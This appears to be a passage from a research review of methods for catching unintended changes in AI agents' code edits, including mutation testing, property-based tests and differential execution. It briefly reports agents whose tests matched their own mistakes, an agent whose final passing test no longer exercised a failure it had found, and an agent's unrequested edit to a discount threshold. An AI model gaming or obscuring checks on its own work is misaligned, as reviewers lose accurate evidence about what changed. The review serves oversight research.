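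All these patches had already passed their tasks' tests, so the experiment mainly shows how well the agents' tests would catch bugs introduced later into working code. It shows less about whether those tests would expose a mistake in the agent's own patch.

### Claude's tests compared with human tests

Leith compared tests written by Claude with human-written tests from two large Python projects, Django and Pandas. The main AI-written sample came from Extractor, a tool for analysing Apple software that Claude Sonnet 4.6 built over several weeks under Leith's direction. Claude usually decided when to write a test. Extractor's code had never been public, so Claude could not have memorised its tests during training.

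Leith scored each test separately, using three methods. One undid the code change that came with the test and checked whether the test then failed. The other two used mutants.

| Measure | Extractor (Claude) | Django | Pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests that fail when their code change is undone | 96.6% | 97.7% | 95.4% |
| Mutants killed, in lines from the same change | 53.2% | 48.0% | 45.0% |
| Mutants killed, in other code the test runs as well | 46.3% | 50.0% | 45.7% |

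Claude's tests did about as well as the human ones on all three. The first measure somewhat overstates test quality, because a test for a new function will always fail once the function is gone, however weak its check. The mutation results don't have this problem. AI raters also looked for design flaws, and Leith checked the serious cases by hand. Critical flaws appeared in 2.0% of the tests for Extractor, 1.5% for Django and 0.3% for Pandas, or only 12 tests in total.

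In Quay, an open-source project that uses Claude, 10.3% of the sampled tests by Opus 4.5 and earlier models had critical flaws, compared with 3.7% for later models. Leith's results cover only Python and Claude, so they may not apply to other languages or models.

A single test's score can also hide a serious gap. One Extractor test killed 57% of the mutants in its code change, an above-average share, but it checked only uppercase text, which the code handled separately from lowercase. Only one mutant altered the lowercase branch, and it survived. Low scores were still a useful warning. Of the 42 Extractor tests with the lowest kill rates, five had real defects, while none of the 25 with the highest did.

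### Writing a whole suite from a specification

Results were much less favourable on a harder task. In *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026), agents had to write a complete test suite for each of 165 command-line programs from a detailed written specification, without seeing the program's code or running it. The researchers prepared an average of 74 mutants per program, each violating one requirement, and counted a kill only if the test passed on the correct program.

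Claude Opus 5 did best, killing 55.5% of the mutants, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 50.1%. The other four models killed between 19% and 38%. Most of the tests were valid. For Opus 5, 96.1% passed on the correct program, and the programs it wrote from the same specifications passed 91.8% of the reference tests. GPT-5.6 Sol's mutation score rose only from 37.7% to 38.1% when it could run the correct program while writing tests. The main difficulty was therefore choosing what to test. For example, one specification required a search command to accept several files, and the mutant ignored every file after the first. Opus 5 killed the mutant by testing the command with two files, while GPT-5.6 Sol missed it because it used only one.

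These results are compatible with Leith's, because the two studies used very different mutants and comparisons. Leith's mutants came from general rules, and each had to survive a single test. Egashira and colleagues deliberately made mutants that few tests could kill. For 73% of them, exactly one test in the reference suite killed the mutant, and a typical reference suite had 679 tests. Most of these mutants are therefore like the `price` edit, which goes wrong only at a total of 100. The similarity between Opus 5's 55.5% and Extractor's 53.2% is a coincidence.

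The tasks also differed. In Extractor, as in the patches that Goel and colleagues examined, the model wrote tests for code it had just been working on. In TestSuiteBench, the model had to write tests covering dozens of requirements at once, and longer specifications tended to lead to lower scores.

TestSuiteBench also has no human score for comparison. A coding agent that could run the finished program wrote the reference suite, which kills every mutant because the researchers built the mutants around it. Agents missed many requirements when they wrote a suite from scratch, but people given the same specifications might miss many too. Leith's study shows that Claude's individual tests can match those of good human projects, which miss about half of the mutants.

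A suite of valid, passing tests therefore gives someone reviewing an agent's edit little assurance about unusual inputs. The surviving mutants are more informative than the mutation score, because each one is a specific change that the suite fails to detect.

### Where the expected values come from

Agents often have the chance to copy a test's expected values from their own new code. In 52% of the patches with test edits that Goel and colleagues could trace, the agent wrote all its tests after the last needed change to the code. Only 8.7% of the patches showed a test failing before the fix and passing afterwards. The timing of tests varied widely between models. GPT-6 Astra wrote at least one test before finishing the fix in 63% of its patches, while Gemini 3.7 Flash did so in 6%.

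Hiding the faulty code from the model helps somewhat. Hamidi and colleagues took test inputs that triggered a fault and asked a model for the expected output, giving it the task description but not the faulty program. With suites chosen by mutation score, the share of faults detected rose by about 7 percentage points on average, and from 1% to 28.6% in the best case, but most of the faults still went undetected.

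Models don't always copy the code in front of them, though. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution*, Haroon, Khan and Gulzar (2026) made small changes to the behaviour of public programs and asked eight models to write tests for the changed versions. Of the 119,163 tests, 23,977 failed, and over 99% of those passed on the original program, which the models had not been shown. In one example, a changed loop skipped the last of ten words, but GPT-5.2 wrote a test that still required a count of ten.

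Haroon and colleagues treat these failures as errors because they asked for tests that fit the new code. The same failures would be valuable to a reviewer looking for unwanted changes. But Leith suggests that the models may have remembered the public programs from training, and they would not have seen a shop's private pricing code there. The condition `total > 100` doesn't look wrong by itself, so a model would need the old version or the shop's rule to know that a member who spends exactly 100 should pay 90.

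## Property-based testing

A reviewer who knows the shop's discount rule can test it without working out any prices by hand. A *property* is a rule that a program's outputs must satisfy for every valid input, such as "a member who spends at least 100 pays less than the total". Property-based testing became popular through QuickCheck, a library for the Haskell language. A widely used Python library is Hypothesis, which works like this:

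1. A *generator* draws an input from a range that the tester describes, such as whole numbers from 0 to 10,000.
2. The test runs the program on that input and checks the property.
3. The library repeats this with new inputs, 100 times by default.
4. If an input breaks the property, the library *shrinks* it. It tries simpler inputs that still break the property and reports the simplest one it finds.

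Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, write the goal as a formula. For a program f with possible inputs X, the test approximates

for every x in X: if pre(x), then P(x, f(x)),

where pre(x) means that the input is valid and P is the property. The test samples only some of the inputs, so a pass is evidence rather than proof.

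Testing a function on many inputs can expose faults that a single example misses. *Teralizer* (2025) describes an absolute-value function whose test checks only `abs(0) == 0`. That test still passes if someone changes the function's `x >= 0` to `x == 0`, but a property-based test that also tries positive numbers fails.

*PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates shrinking with a faulty sorting function. The function picks one number, splits the rest into smaller and larger ones, and loses any that equal the number it picked. A long random list with a repeated number might reveal the fault, but a person would struggle to see why. Shrinking would reduce the list to something like `[0, 0]`, which makes it easy to see that repeated values cause the fault.

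The same function shows how easily a property can be too weak. The property "the output is in order" holds even when the function drops numbers. The sorting example on the front page of Hypothesis's documentation also compares the *set* of values before and after, but sets ignore repeats, so the faulty function would pass that check too. A tester has to check that each value appears as often in the output as in the input.

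### Kinds of property

Most properties belong to one of a few families.

| Kind | One-line example |
|---|---|
| Round trip: undoing an operation gives back the original | `decode(encode(x)) == x` |
| Invariant: every output meets a fixed condition | `len(my_sort(xs)) == len(xs)` |
| Relation between two runs, also called a metamorphic property | `price(t, True) <= price(t, False)` |
| Agreement with a simple model: a slower, plainer program gives the same answer | `fast_sort(xs) == slow_sort(xs)` |

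Checking a relation between two runs is useful when nobody knows the correct output of either. The example in the table requires only that members never pay more than other customers.

Ravi and Coblenz (2025) found in *An Empirical Evaluation of Property-Based Testing in Python* that tests that look for exceptions, check types or check whether a collection contains an item were over 19 times more effective at detecting mutants than other kinds of property-based tests. These checks take little effort to write and are worth having, but none of them would detect a price of 100 that should have been 90.

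### Two properties of `price`

The first test below checks that the price never exceeds the total. The second checks that a member who spends at least 100 gets a discount.

```python
@given(st.integers(0, 10_000), st.booleans())
def test_never_above_total(total, member):
    assert price(total, member) <= total

@given(st.integers(100, 10_000))
def test_member_discount(total):
    assert price(total, True) < total
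```

The first property holds for every input in the range in both the old version and the agent's version, so testing it can't catch the edit, no matter how many times the test runs. The second property fails in the agent's version only when the total is exactly 100, so its test catches the edit only if the generator produces 100.

A plain random draw from that range would rarely pick 100. Hypothesis favours the ends of a wide range, giving each endpoint an extra 2 chances in 128 on a typical draw. Because this generator's range starts at 100, a run of 100 inputs is very likely to include that value.

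If the tester had drawn totals from 0 and skipped those below 100, the boundary would no longer be an endpoint of the range. Hypothesis might still find it. Since April 2025, the library has searched the program's source code for constants to use as inputs. It tries one in about 5% of integer draws, and 100 appears in both versions of `price`. This would help less in a large program with hundreds of constants. It might not help at all if the agent had written `total >= 101`, since 100 might then appear nowhere in the source.

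Running a property-based test for longer usually helps less than improving its generator. Of the mutants that property-based tests found in Ravi and Coblenz's experiments, 76% turned up within the first 20 inputs.

The rule can also be too loose. `test_member_discount` would accept a discount of any size, so it would miss the earlier mutant that divides by 11 instead of 10. Requiring `price(total, True) == total - total // 10` would catch both that mutant and the agent's edit.

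### Properties that move with the program

A property can look strict but be unable to fail when the test takes its input range from the code it checks. Suppose the shop stores its threshold in a constant, `DISCOUNT_FROM = 100`, and the test draws totals from `DISCOUNT_FROM` upwards. If an agent changes the constant to 101, the generator also starts at 101, so the test never tries a total of 100 and still passes.

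Canedo (2026), in *Oracles That Cannot Fail*, measured this problem in an air traffic control simulator. One test checked the width of the racetrack-shaped path that a waiting aircraft flies. A mutant lowered the aircraft's speed from 230 to 200 knots, which made the path 24% narrower. The test allowed an error of only 6%, but it passed because it calculated the expected width from the same wrong speed.

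Across 366 mutants, the simulator's property tests killed only 3 that its hand-written tests missed, while the hand-written tests killed 64 that the property tests missed. Changing the racetrack test to take its speed from the published flight procedure killed 8 more of the 46 mutants in that part of the program. These results come from one simulator, whose author also wrote both sets of tests.

Ordinary tests also caught more mutants in a broader sample, the 40 Python projects that Ravi and Coblenz studied. Canedo reports that ordinary tests caught 1,365 of the 1,610 mutants that any test detected, while property tests caught 467. But projects have far fewer property tests, and each one was roughly 50 times as effective as an ordinary test. Only about 15% of the detected mutants were caught by both kinds, so it makes sense to use them together.

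### When the edit is meant to change behaviour

In the earlier example, the request was for 20% off members' totals of 500 or more, but the agent also changed `>=` to `>` at 100. Comparing the old and new versions on every total up to 10,000 gives 9,502 differences, 9,501 of them intended. `test_member_discount` passes on all the intended ones, because members who spend 500 or more still pay less than the total, and fails only at 100.

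A property can also expose an omission, which comparing the two versions can't do. For example, a test that checks that members get 20% off at 500 would fail if the agent left out the new discount.

These tests don't depend on the old version, but somebody has to know the rule. Looser rules stay valid through more requested changes. The exact 10% formula above would raise a false alarm after the shop introduced the 20% discount, while `price(total, True) < total` would not. If the shop decided to apply the discount only to totals above 100, even the looser rule would need changing.

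A rule that sounds obvious can be wrong. In the correct program, a member pays 99 for a total of 99 but 90 for a total of 100 because of a discount. A tester who didn't know about the discount might assume that a customer who spends more never pays less, and report the lower price as a bug.

### An agent that looks for rules

Writing good properties takes time and knowledge of the program, so researchers have tried having language models write them. Early results were poor. In *Can Large Language Models Write Good Property-Based Tests?* (2023), the models covered at most 21% of the documented properties, where a property counted as covered if the model's test failed on at least one mutant that violated it.

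*Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) did much better with an agent that could run and revise its tests. The agent, based on Claude Opus 4.1, read a module's code and documentation, proposed properties and tested them. When a test failed, it considered whether the program or the test was at fault. After one test passed, the agent noticed that it had wrapped the whole test in code that suppressed errors. It removed the wrapper and found a bug.

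The agent examined 100 Python packages and wrote 984 bug reports. The researchers reviewed 50, drawn from the 80% that a model had scored highest, and judged 56% to be valid bugs and 32% to be valid and worth reporting to the package's maintainers. The two reviewers often disagreed before settling on these figures. Of the 21 reports with a perfect score on a later rubric, 18 were valid. The researchers estimated a cost of about $10 per valid bug.

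One real bug was in NumPy, a numerical library with hundreds of millions of monthly downloads. A function that should return only non-negative random numbers sometimes returned negative ones, and the maintainers accepted a fix.

The agent also reported that a date library placed Easter on days other than Sunday in some years of the Julian calendar, but the maintainers replied that this was intended, because of how the Julian and Gregorian calendars relate. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues conclude in *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing* that when code rests on an unstated assumption, only its maintainers can decide which property is correct.

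### Planted bugs

The Python study measured how many of the agent's reports were right but not how many bugs it missed. Jing and colleagues measured missed bugs in May 2026 by planting 365 bugs in 40 Python libraries, across 100 problems. Each bug violates a documented rule but isn't caught by the library's existing tests, so the benchmark is a fairly close match for silent behavioural changes. An agent counts as finding a bug if one of its tests fails with the bug present and passes once the researchers remove only that bug.

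When told to write property-based tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 83.4% of the bugs, the most of the nine models. Claude Opus 4.8 found 81.2%, and the weakest model found 42.1%. These scores could be too low for ordinary bugs, because the researchers dropped problems that two test models had both solved completely. They could also be too high, because every bug had to be one that a property could expose.

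Compared with an open-ended request for a failing test, the instructions changed the share of bugs found by between −8 and +42 percentage points. Opus 4.8 gained the most, rising from 39.3%. Under the open-ended request, it found at least one bug in 97% of problems but usually stopped there, and it found every bug in only 12%. Nearly all of the gain came from telling it to use Hypothesis and cover the whole specification. Adding a lesson on kinds of property made almost no difference. A supervisor who asks an agent to "check for problems" may therefore get a much less thorough search than the agent is capable of.

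Asking for properties also changed how the tests went wrong. In a sample of failures under the open-ended request, 59% involved a wrong expected value. With properties, 62% were generator failures. In half of these, the generator used a range that missed the bug, and in the other half it used a filter that discarded the inputs that would have triggered it.

Combining methods helped more than choosing the best one. Sonnet 4.6's property tests found 86.8% of the bugs in at least two of three runs. Adding the bugs that its ordinary tests found at least that often raised the total to 95.1%.

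### Compilers, databases and other large programs

Naziri and colleagues tried the agent from the Python study, now running Claude Opus 5, on ten programs in five domains: deep learning libraries, databases, system software, compilers and engines that serve language models. They reported 180 bugs. By the study's publication in October 2026, maintainers had confirmed 109, rejected 3 and not yet answered the rest. Other people had already reported 44 of the confirmed bugs. The other 65 were new, and each program had at least one of them.

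Only 24 of the 180 were crashes, uncaught errors or hangs, and the rest were wrong results. For example, the agent tested cronie, a program that runs jobs on a schedule, by writing a 92-line model of its manual and comparing cronie with the model. According to the manual, a job set for every second day of the week, starting on Sunday, should not run on a Monday, but cronie's list of upcoming runs included midnight on Monday.

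The low rejection rate is largely due to filtering. A second agent discarded likely false alarms, and the researchers read and reproduced every bug before reporting it. When they sampled 30 unfiltered test failures from another part of the study, only 9 were real bugs.

The agent's generators explored less of some programs than specialised *fuzzers*, which feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs and mostly watch for crashes. In 12-hour runs on two compilers and the PostgreSQL database, the agent's tests reached 73–85% of the branches that the leading fuzzer reached. This comparison favours the fuzzers, because they tested each whole program while the agent's tests targeted 30 features. On PyTorch, where every tool tested the same 50 functions, the agent's tests covered more than either fuzzer.

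Still, the best compiler fuzzer found 23 crashes and the agent found 4, with none in common. Fuzzers are good at generating unusual inputs but usually have no rule for what the output should be. Naziri and colleagues suggest combining fuzzers with properties that a model extracts from documentation.

### Reviewing an edit with properties

These studies looked for existing bugs or ones that researchers had planted. None measured how many unwanted changes property-based testing would catch in live AI edits, or how many false alarms a reviewer would face.

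Unlike the agents in these studies, a reviewer has access to the old version of the code. A property that passes on the old version and fails on the new one points to something the edit changed. The mistaken rule about spending more and paying less fails on both versions, so the reviewer could set it aside when judging the edit.

The rules are harder to find. Of the tests that Naziri and colleagues examined, 78% checked a property stated in the documentation and 14% checked one stated in the code itself. The shop's rule about spending exactly 100 is unwritten, so an agent would have to rely on the old code, and a model that checks its own edit may repeat its misunderstanding.

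Properties give a less expert supervisor something they can judge. Even if the shop's owner couldn't read `price`, they could confirm that members who spend 100 should get a discount. This works less well when the property is that the code agrees with a model, because someone then has to trust the model, and cronie's model was 92 lines long.

Someone also has to check which inputs the generator leaves out. In one session that Naziri and colleagues describe, the agent found and reported a failure in a PyTorch function, but its final test no longer generated the inputs that caused it. A supervisor who saw only the passing test would not have known about the failure.

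## Differential execution of the old and new versions

Unlike property-based testing, differential execution doesn't need anyone to write a rule, as long as the old version of the program still runs. Nobody has to work out a price by hand either. Each mismatch between the old and new versions points to something the edit changed, but somebody still has to decide whether the shop wanted that change.

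### What counts as a difference

Hu, Cadar and Pradel (2026), in *DiffTestGen*, define a *behavioural difference* using a test that runs on both versions. Let o_old and o_new be the outputs, and let e_old and e_new be the types of any errors that stop the test. The test exposes a behavioural difference in any of these cases:

- Neither version raises an error, and o_old ≠ o_new.
- Only one version raises an error.
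- Both versions raise errors, and e_old ≠ e_new.

Before comparing outputs, their tool removes incidental details such as timestamps. It also runs every test twice on each version and discards any test whose result changes between runs on either version.

The definition misses some changes. Two versions that raise the same type of error with different messages count as the same. The output also includes only what the test prints, so a test that prints whether a customer got a discount can't reveal that the discount fell from 10% to 9%.

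### Choosing the inputs

Whether the tool finds anything depends on which inputs it tries. Suppose it draws totals evenly from 0 to 9,999 and decides membership by a coin flip. There are then 20,000 equally likely inputs, and the two versions of `price` disagree on one of them. If each draw exposes the difference with probability p = 1/20,000, the chance that n independent draws all miss it is

(1 − p)^n.

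For n = 2,000, the chance of a miss is about 0.90, so the tool would probably find nothing. Reducing that chance to 5% takes ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), or about 60,000 draws, which is three times the number of possible inputs because random draws often repeat.

| How the tool chooses inputs | Inputs tried | Chance of exposing the `price` edit |
|---|---|---|
| The three existing tests | 3 | 0% |
| Random draws | 2,000 | 10% |
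| Random draws | 60,000 | 95% |
| Every possible input once | 20,000 | 100% |
| Recorded purchases, if 1 in 200 is a member spending exactly 100 | 600 | 95% |
| Members spending 99, 100 and 101 | 3 | 100% |

The same arithmetic limits what a reviewer can conclude from finding no difference. After 2,000 random inputs without a mismatch, the reviewer can be 95% confident that the versions disagree on less than about 0.15% of the inputs that the generator produces, but the `price` edit affects only 0.005% of them. Trying every input would show whether the two versions of `price` differ, but most functions take text, lists or the contents of a database, which have too many possible values for any tool to try.

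A project's existing tests are the easiest source of inputs. The tool can ignore their expected values and compare the two versions' outputs, which helps when a test has a good input but a weak check. In the experiment by Hamidi and colleagues, most of the faults that test suites triggered went undetected because the checks were weak. Comparing the faulty programs with correct ones on the same inputs would have exposed all of them.

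Recorded traffic from real users gives common inputs more weight, which is useful if many members spend exactly 100, but the recording has to be large enough. *FIRE* (Nadgowda, Mitra et al., 2026) describes how Meta replays recorded requests to the old and new versions of its recommendation services to compare their speed and reliability. Meta can also compare outputs, such as the order of recommendations. The recordings contain between one in 100,000 and one in 14,800 of the eligible requests, usually from the last one to four hours. If a rare kind of request arrived 1,000 times in that period, the recording would have a 1% to 7% chance of including at least one of them. A recording from a few hours on a Tuesday would probably also miss anything the program does only at the end of the month.

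Fuzzing generates inputs rather than relying on what users did. Many fuzzers keep the inputs that reach new code and vary them further. Branch coverage helps little with `price`, because a few ordinary purchases already take every branch in both versions.

Generated inputs also have to be valid. If totals are never negative in practice, the old and new versions may handle a negative total differently without it mattering, and a tool that tries one would raise a false alarm. *LLM-Powered Test Case Generation for Detecting Bugs in Plausible Programs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that 40.10% of the inputs a language model wrote directly from a specification broke the specification's constraints. More of the inputs were valid when the model instead wrote a small program to generate them.

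A model can avoid most of this searching by reading the edit. The agent replaced `>=` with `>` in a comparison with 100, and the two operators give different results only when the total is 100.

### Aiming tests at the changed code

In a large project, it can be hard to run the changed line at all. The edit may be inside a private function, which other parts of the project use but outside code should not call directly. DiffTestGen, the tool that Hu and colleagues built, looks for a way in and then has a model write the tests:

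1. It lists the functions that the edit changed and uses the project's documentation and naming conventions to sort public functions from private ones.
2. For each private function, it traces the chain of callers backwards until it reaches public functions. It keeps the shortest route from each public function, up to five routes in total. In marshmallow, a library that converts and checks data, a test can reach the private `_run_validator` by calling the public `validate`.
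3. It gives a language model the edit, the changed functions and instructions for calling them, and asks for 20 tests that expose differences.
4. It checks that each test is valid Python and doesn't call private functions, then runs the test on both versions. The model gets up to five attempts to repair errors at each stage.
5. It measures how many of the changed lines the tests ran. If some remain, it picks the earlier test that came closest to them, marks the missing lines in the code and asks the model for more tests. It stops when the tests have run every changed line or when a round brings no improvement.

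A deleted line exists only in the old version and an added line only in the new one, so step 5 uses a measure that counts both, called *union coverage*:

union coverage = (changed lines run in old version + changed lines run in new version) / (changed lines in old version + changed lines in new version)

The `price` edit changes one line in each version. The call `price(150, True)` runs both changed lines, but both versions return 135. Coverage of the changed lines is then (1 + 1) / (1 + 1) = 100%, so DiffTestGen would stop after its first round of tests. It would find the difference only if one of those tests used a total of 100. A model that has just read the edit would probably try that total, but coverage would be 100% even if it didn't.

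Hu and colleagues tested DiffTestGen on 439 pull requests from four Python projects, using the small model GPT-5 mini. It exposed at least one difference in 350 of them, or 80%. With the same model, Testora, the earlier tool it builds on, exposed differences in 251, or in 277 with 100 tests requested per pull request instead of 20. Most of the improvement came from including information in the prompt about how to reach the changed code. Adding only that information to Testora raised its total to 330, while adding only the coverage feedback raised it to 261. In one pull request, a developer had added a single line to an image-processing function in Keras, a machine-learning library. Every Testora test crashed on an import of something that didn't exist, so none reached the new line.

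The 80% figure is hard to interpret as a detection rate. In 69 of the pull requests, none of the tools exposed a difference, but many of those edits, such as improved type annotations, may not have changed any behaviour. In another 20, one of the Testora runs exposed a difference and DiffTestGen didn't. A pull request also counts as a success as soon as the tool finds one difference, which is probably one that the developer intended. If the shop asked for 20% off totals of 500 or more, a test with a total of 600 would be enough for a success, even if no test used a total of 100 and the unrequested change went unnoticed.

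*ADAPT* (Haratian, Akar and Tüzün, 2026) tests an agent on 426 bug fixes from SWE-bench Verified, all intended to change behaviour. The agent reads an edit and writes tests that should fail on the old version and pass on the new one. A separate tool runs the tests on both. If they all pass on the old version, the tool reports that they are too general to detect the change, and the agent tries again. The agent produced a suitable test for 383 of the fixes (89.9%) with GPT-5 mini, and for 62.0% with the older GPT-4o. So even a small model can usually demonstrate a deliberate change, although a bug fix is easier to demonstrate than an unmentioned side effect.

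ADAPT treats the new code as correct. For the agent's edit to `price`, it would aim for the test `price(100, True) == 100`, which fails on the old version and passes on the new one. Adding that test to the suite would be an example of the Regression Only Trap. Showing it to a reviewer with the old result of 90 would expose the mistake.

### Refactorings that pass their tests

Refactoring is the simplest use of differential execution, because any difference in behavior on a valid input is a mistake. In *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, Dristi and Dwyer (2026) asked six models to make short Python programs either faster or simpler. The prompts told the models to return a program unchanged if they couldn't improve it safely. The researchers removed results that timed out or didn't compile, then ran each of the remaining 3,538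 refactorings and its original on 1,000 or 2,000 fuzzed inputs. They counted a single mismatch as a failure.

The share of refactorings that changed the program's behaviour ranged from 19% for GPT-4o to 35% for Codestral. It was about 26% both when the model was asked for simpler code and when it was asked for faster code. The programs came from three sets of coding exercises that have their own tests, and about a fifth of the faulty refactorings passed all of those tests.

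| Exercises | Average tests per exercise | Refactorings that changed behaviour | Share of those that passed every test |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 3.0 | 194 of 766 (25.3%) | 21.6% |
| HumanEval | 7.7 | 333 of 1,507 (22.1%) | 20.7% |
| APPS | 21.2 | 406 of 1,265 (32.1%) | 22.4% |

The existing tests missed a mistake in 202 of the 3,538 refactorings (5.7%). Having more tests didn't obviously help. APPS has seven times as many tests per exercise as MBPP, but its tests missed a slightly larger share, perhaps because its programs are more complex or because many of its tests check the same thing.

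Most of the models were already old when the study appeared in February 2026 (GPT-4o dates from 2024), so these percentages shouldn't be applied to current agents. Newer models did better on harder code in the refactoring benchmark by Wang and colleagues, where 13.5% of in-place edits failed the behaviour checks. Translation into another language remained difficult, and the share of translations that preserved behaviour fell from 65.0% for single modules to 32.6% for packages, which are several times larger. Both studies could also have missed narrow differences. An evenly spread sample of 2,000 inputs would miss the `price` edit nine times out of ten.

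The February study relied on descriptions of valid inputs that people had checked by hand. In October, *DIFUZZI* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2026) automated that work. A language model writes an input generator, then the tool tries it on 100 random byte strings and sends any errors back to the model. A fuzzer then compares the two programs on up to 1,000 different inputs, or as many as it can run in a minute.

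They tested the tool on 500 pairs of programs and compared it with three language models that judged each pair by reading the code. When the second program was a mutant of the first, the tool detected every behavioural difference that the exercises' own tests could detect, and the models detected at least 95%. When the second program was a separate solution to the same exercise, the tool detected 92% and the models between 51% and 82%. The comparison leaves out differences that the exercises' tests miss, so it doesn't show how well the tool would do on edits like the one to `price`.

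The models were also unreliable when asked for inputs to support their claims that two programs behaved differently. For the separate solutions, 11% of the inputs from Qwen 2.5 Coder and 86% of those from Kimi K2.5 made the programs produce different outputs. DIFUZZI reports an input only after it has produced two different outputs, so a reviewer can rerun it instead of trusting a model's reading of the code.

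### Security patches

The old version is a poor reference for a security patch, because it contains the hole that the patch should close. AutoPatchBench, a benchmark that Meta released in April 2025, compares AI patches with human fixes instead. It contains 136 vulnerabilities that fuzzers had found in real C and C++ programs. Each AI patch has to pass three checks:

1. The patched program builds and no longer crashes on the input that exposed the vulnerability.
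2. The program survives ten minutes of further fuzzing.
3. The program behaves like the human fix on a variety of fuzzed inputs.

The third check is complicated because the AI and the human may have patched different functions. The tool finds where the chains of calls leading to the two patches meet. It then uses a debugger to compare arguments, return values and local variables in the function above that point.

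Meta tried several models on 113 of the simpler vulnerabilities. About 60% of their patches passed the first check, but only 5–11% passed all three. Some patches stopped the crash without fixing its cause, and the later checks caught most of these. The models are now old, and they used a basic program that could patch only one function, so the success rates don't describe current agents.

The results are more useful as a test of the comparison itself. Security experts examined 44 patches that had passed the first two checks.

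| | Behaved like the human fix | Behaved differently |
|---|---|---|
| Experts accepted the patch | 5 | 0 |
| Experts rejected the patch | 7 | 32 |

The comparison caught 32 of the 39 wrong patches, all of which had survived fuzzing. But seven of the 12 patches that passed were wrong, so a pass was not a good reason to accept a patch. The comparison rejected none of the five correct patches, but five is too few to show that false alarms are rare. A reviewer of a new patch wouldn't have a human fix to compare it with, but could still compare it with the old version on inputs that don't trigger the vulnerability.

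### Running old and new side by side

Teams that rewrite a whole component with AI can keep the old version and run both for days. *We Rewrote JSONata with AI in a Day, Saved $500K/Year* (Barak, 2026) describes such a rewrite at Reco, a security company that applies thousands of detection rules to billions of events. Reco's researchers write the rules in JSONata, a language for querying data, and the company had been using JSONata's standard JavaScript implementation. An AI agent wrote a new implementation in Go in about seven hours, working until it passed 1,778 tests from JSONata's official suite.

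Reco then ran the new implementation in *shadow mode*. Both versions processed the same events, but Reco used only the old version's results and logged every mismatch. The new version had passed all its tests, but engineers found and fixed more edge cases over the next few days. They switched to the new version after three days in a row without a mismatch. They also found cases where the old version broke JSONata's specification, so some of the differences were improvements.

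This is strong evidence about the rules and events Reco had that week, but weaker evidence about future rules that use parts of JSONata no current rule uses.

Kling set a stricter standard when translating part of the Ladybird browser's JavaScript engine from C++ to Rust. According to Kling (2026), in *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI*, the AI tools Claude Code and Codex produced about 25,000 lines in two weeks under close direction. The translated part turns JavaScript into bytecode, a list of simpler instructions that the rest of the engine carries out. Kling required the C++ and Rust versions to produce byte-for-byte identical bytecode. Comparing bytecode can expose a mistake in a branch that a web page never takes, which comparing the page's behaviour would miss.

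The translation caused no regressions in 65,359 tests. Kling also browsed the web with both versions running and checked that they agreed on every script, and Ladybird (2026) offers this mode as a setting. A drawback of such a strict comparison is that the Rust code has to copy arbitrary details of the old code, because cleaner code that produced different but equally good bytecode would fail.

Using the old version as the reference also prevents an agent from choosing its own expected results. In Apache SkyWalking's *Agentic Vibe Coding in a Mature OSS Project* (2026), a maintainer describes using AI to replace the scripting engines in a software monitoring system. Claude sometimes wrote tests whose expected values matched its own mistakes. The maintainer also ran more than 1,290 expressions through both the old and new engines and required identical results, so Claude couldn't make those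 checks pass by changing the expected values.

### Randomness, timing and side effects

Programs that give different results on the same input are hard to compare. Suppose a program prints the result of a coin flip, and an edit doesn't affect the flip. If a tool runs each version twice and discards unstable results, as DiffTestGen does, it will still report a difference one time in eight, when one version gives heads twice and the other gives tails twice. With three runs each, this happens one time in 32. Fixing the random seed makes each run repeatable, but an edit that harmlessly draws one extra random number can then change all the later results.

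Tools often ignore values that are likely to vary, which can hide real changes. AutoPatchBench runs each input three times and ignores whatever differs between runs. It also ignores any field whose name contains "time" or "build", because these fields caused false alarms. That rule would skip a field called `timeout`, even if the patch had changed its value from 30 seconds to 3.

Concurrency, where several tasks run at once, causes a similar problem. Nadgowda and colleagues describe a change to one of Meta's services that made it cancel timed-out requests but leave a background task running. The task could then try to read memory that the service had already freed, and crash, but only if the request timed out while the task was running. Replay altered the timing, so requests that had completed normally the first time could trigger the crash. A tool that discards unstable results might throw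 away the only evidence of such a fault. For changes to threads and queues, the SkyWalking maintainer relied on tests that start the entire server.

Many programs also read and change data outside themselves. If the old version of a shop's payment code runs first and takes 90 from a customer's balance, the new version starts with a different balance. Each version needs its own copy of the data, or a tool has to reset the data between runs. Copies can be hard to keep up to date. At Meta, some services depend on huge stores of constantly changing data, and an old copy can make the same request give a different result that has nothing to do with the edit.

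Letting the new version use the real services avoids that problem but can do damage. One experimental change at Meta sent wrongly shaped data to a shared prediction service, and the affected machines couldn't serve requests until somebody restarted them. In another case, replaying old requests made an unused model appear to be still in use, which delayed its removal. Nadgowda and colleagues recommend using separate copies of services where practical. Over 90 days, the copies of one ranking service had more than 200,000 abnormal exits, many of them repeats of the same crash, without directly affecting the machines that served users.

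When a program's main job is to change data, the tool has to compare the changes as well as the return values. Joko's *Migrating business-critical code safely with golden master logs* explains how the shopping-app company did this while rewriting the code that pays customers cash back. Both versions logged a line just before every database write or message. The engineers sorted the fields, split batches into single transactions and rounded times to the hour so that the logs would match. An AI agent then investigated the mismatches and proposed fixes.

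The comparison ran for ten weeks, covered more than ten million transactions, and caught many unintended changes. For example, the old code calculated possible cash back for every transaction, while the new code did so only after matching the transaction to a customer. Running both versions also doubled the requests to Joko's partners and hit their limits. Because the times in the logs were rounded, a half-hour delay in a payment could go unnoticed.

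An edit that changes an interface can cause too many differences. If it renames the parameter `member` to `is_member`, any test that uses either name will crash on one of the two versions. Under the definition by Hu and colleagues, all these crashes are behavioural differences, and a reviewer could easily miss a changed price among them. For a renaming, the reviewer can write a small adapter that translates between the two names and then compare the prices, but there may be nothing to compare if the edit adds a new function or splits one call into three.

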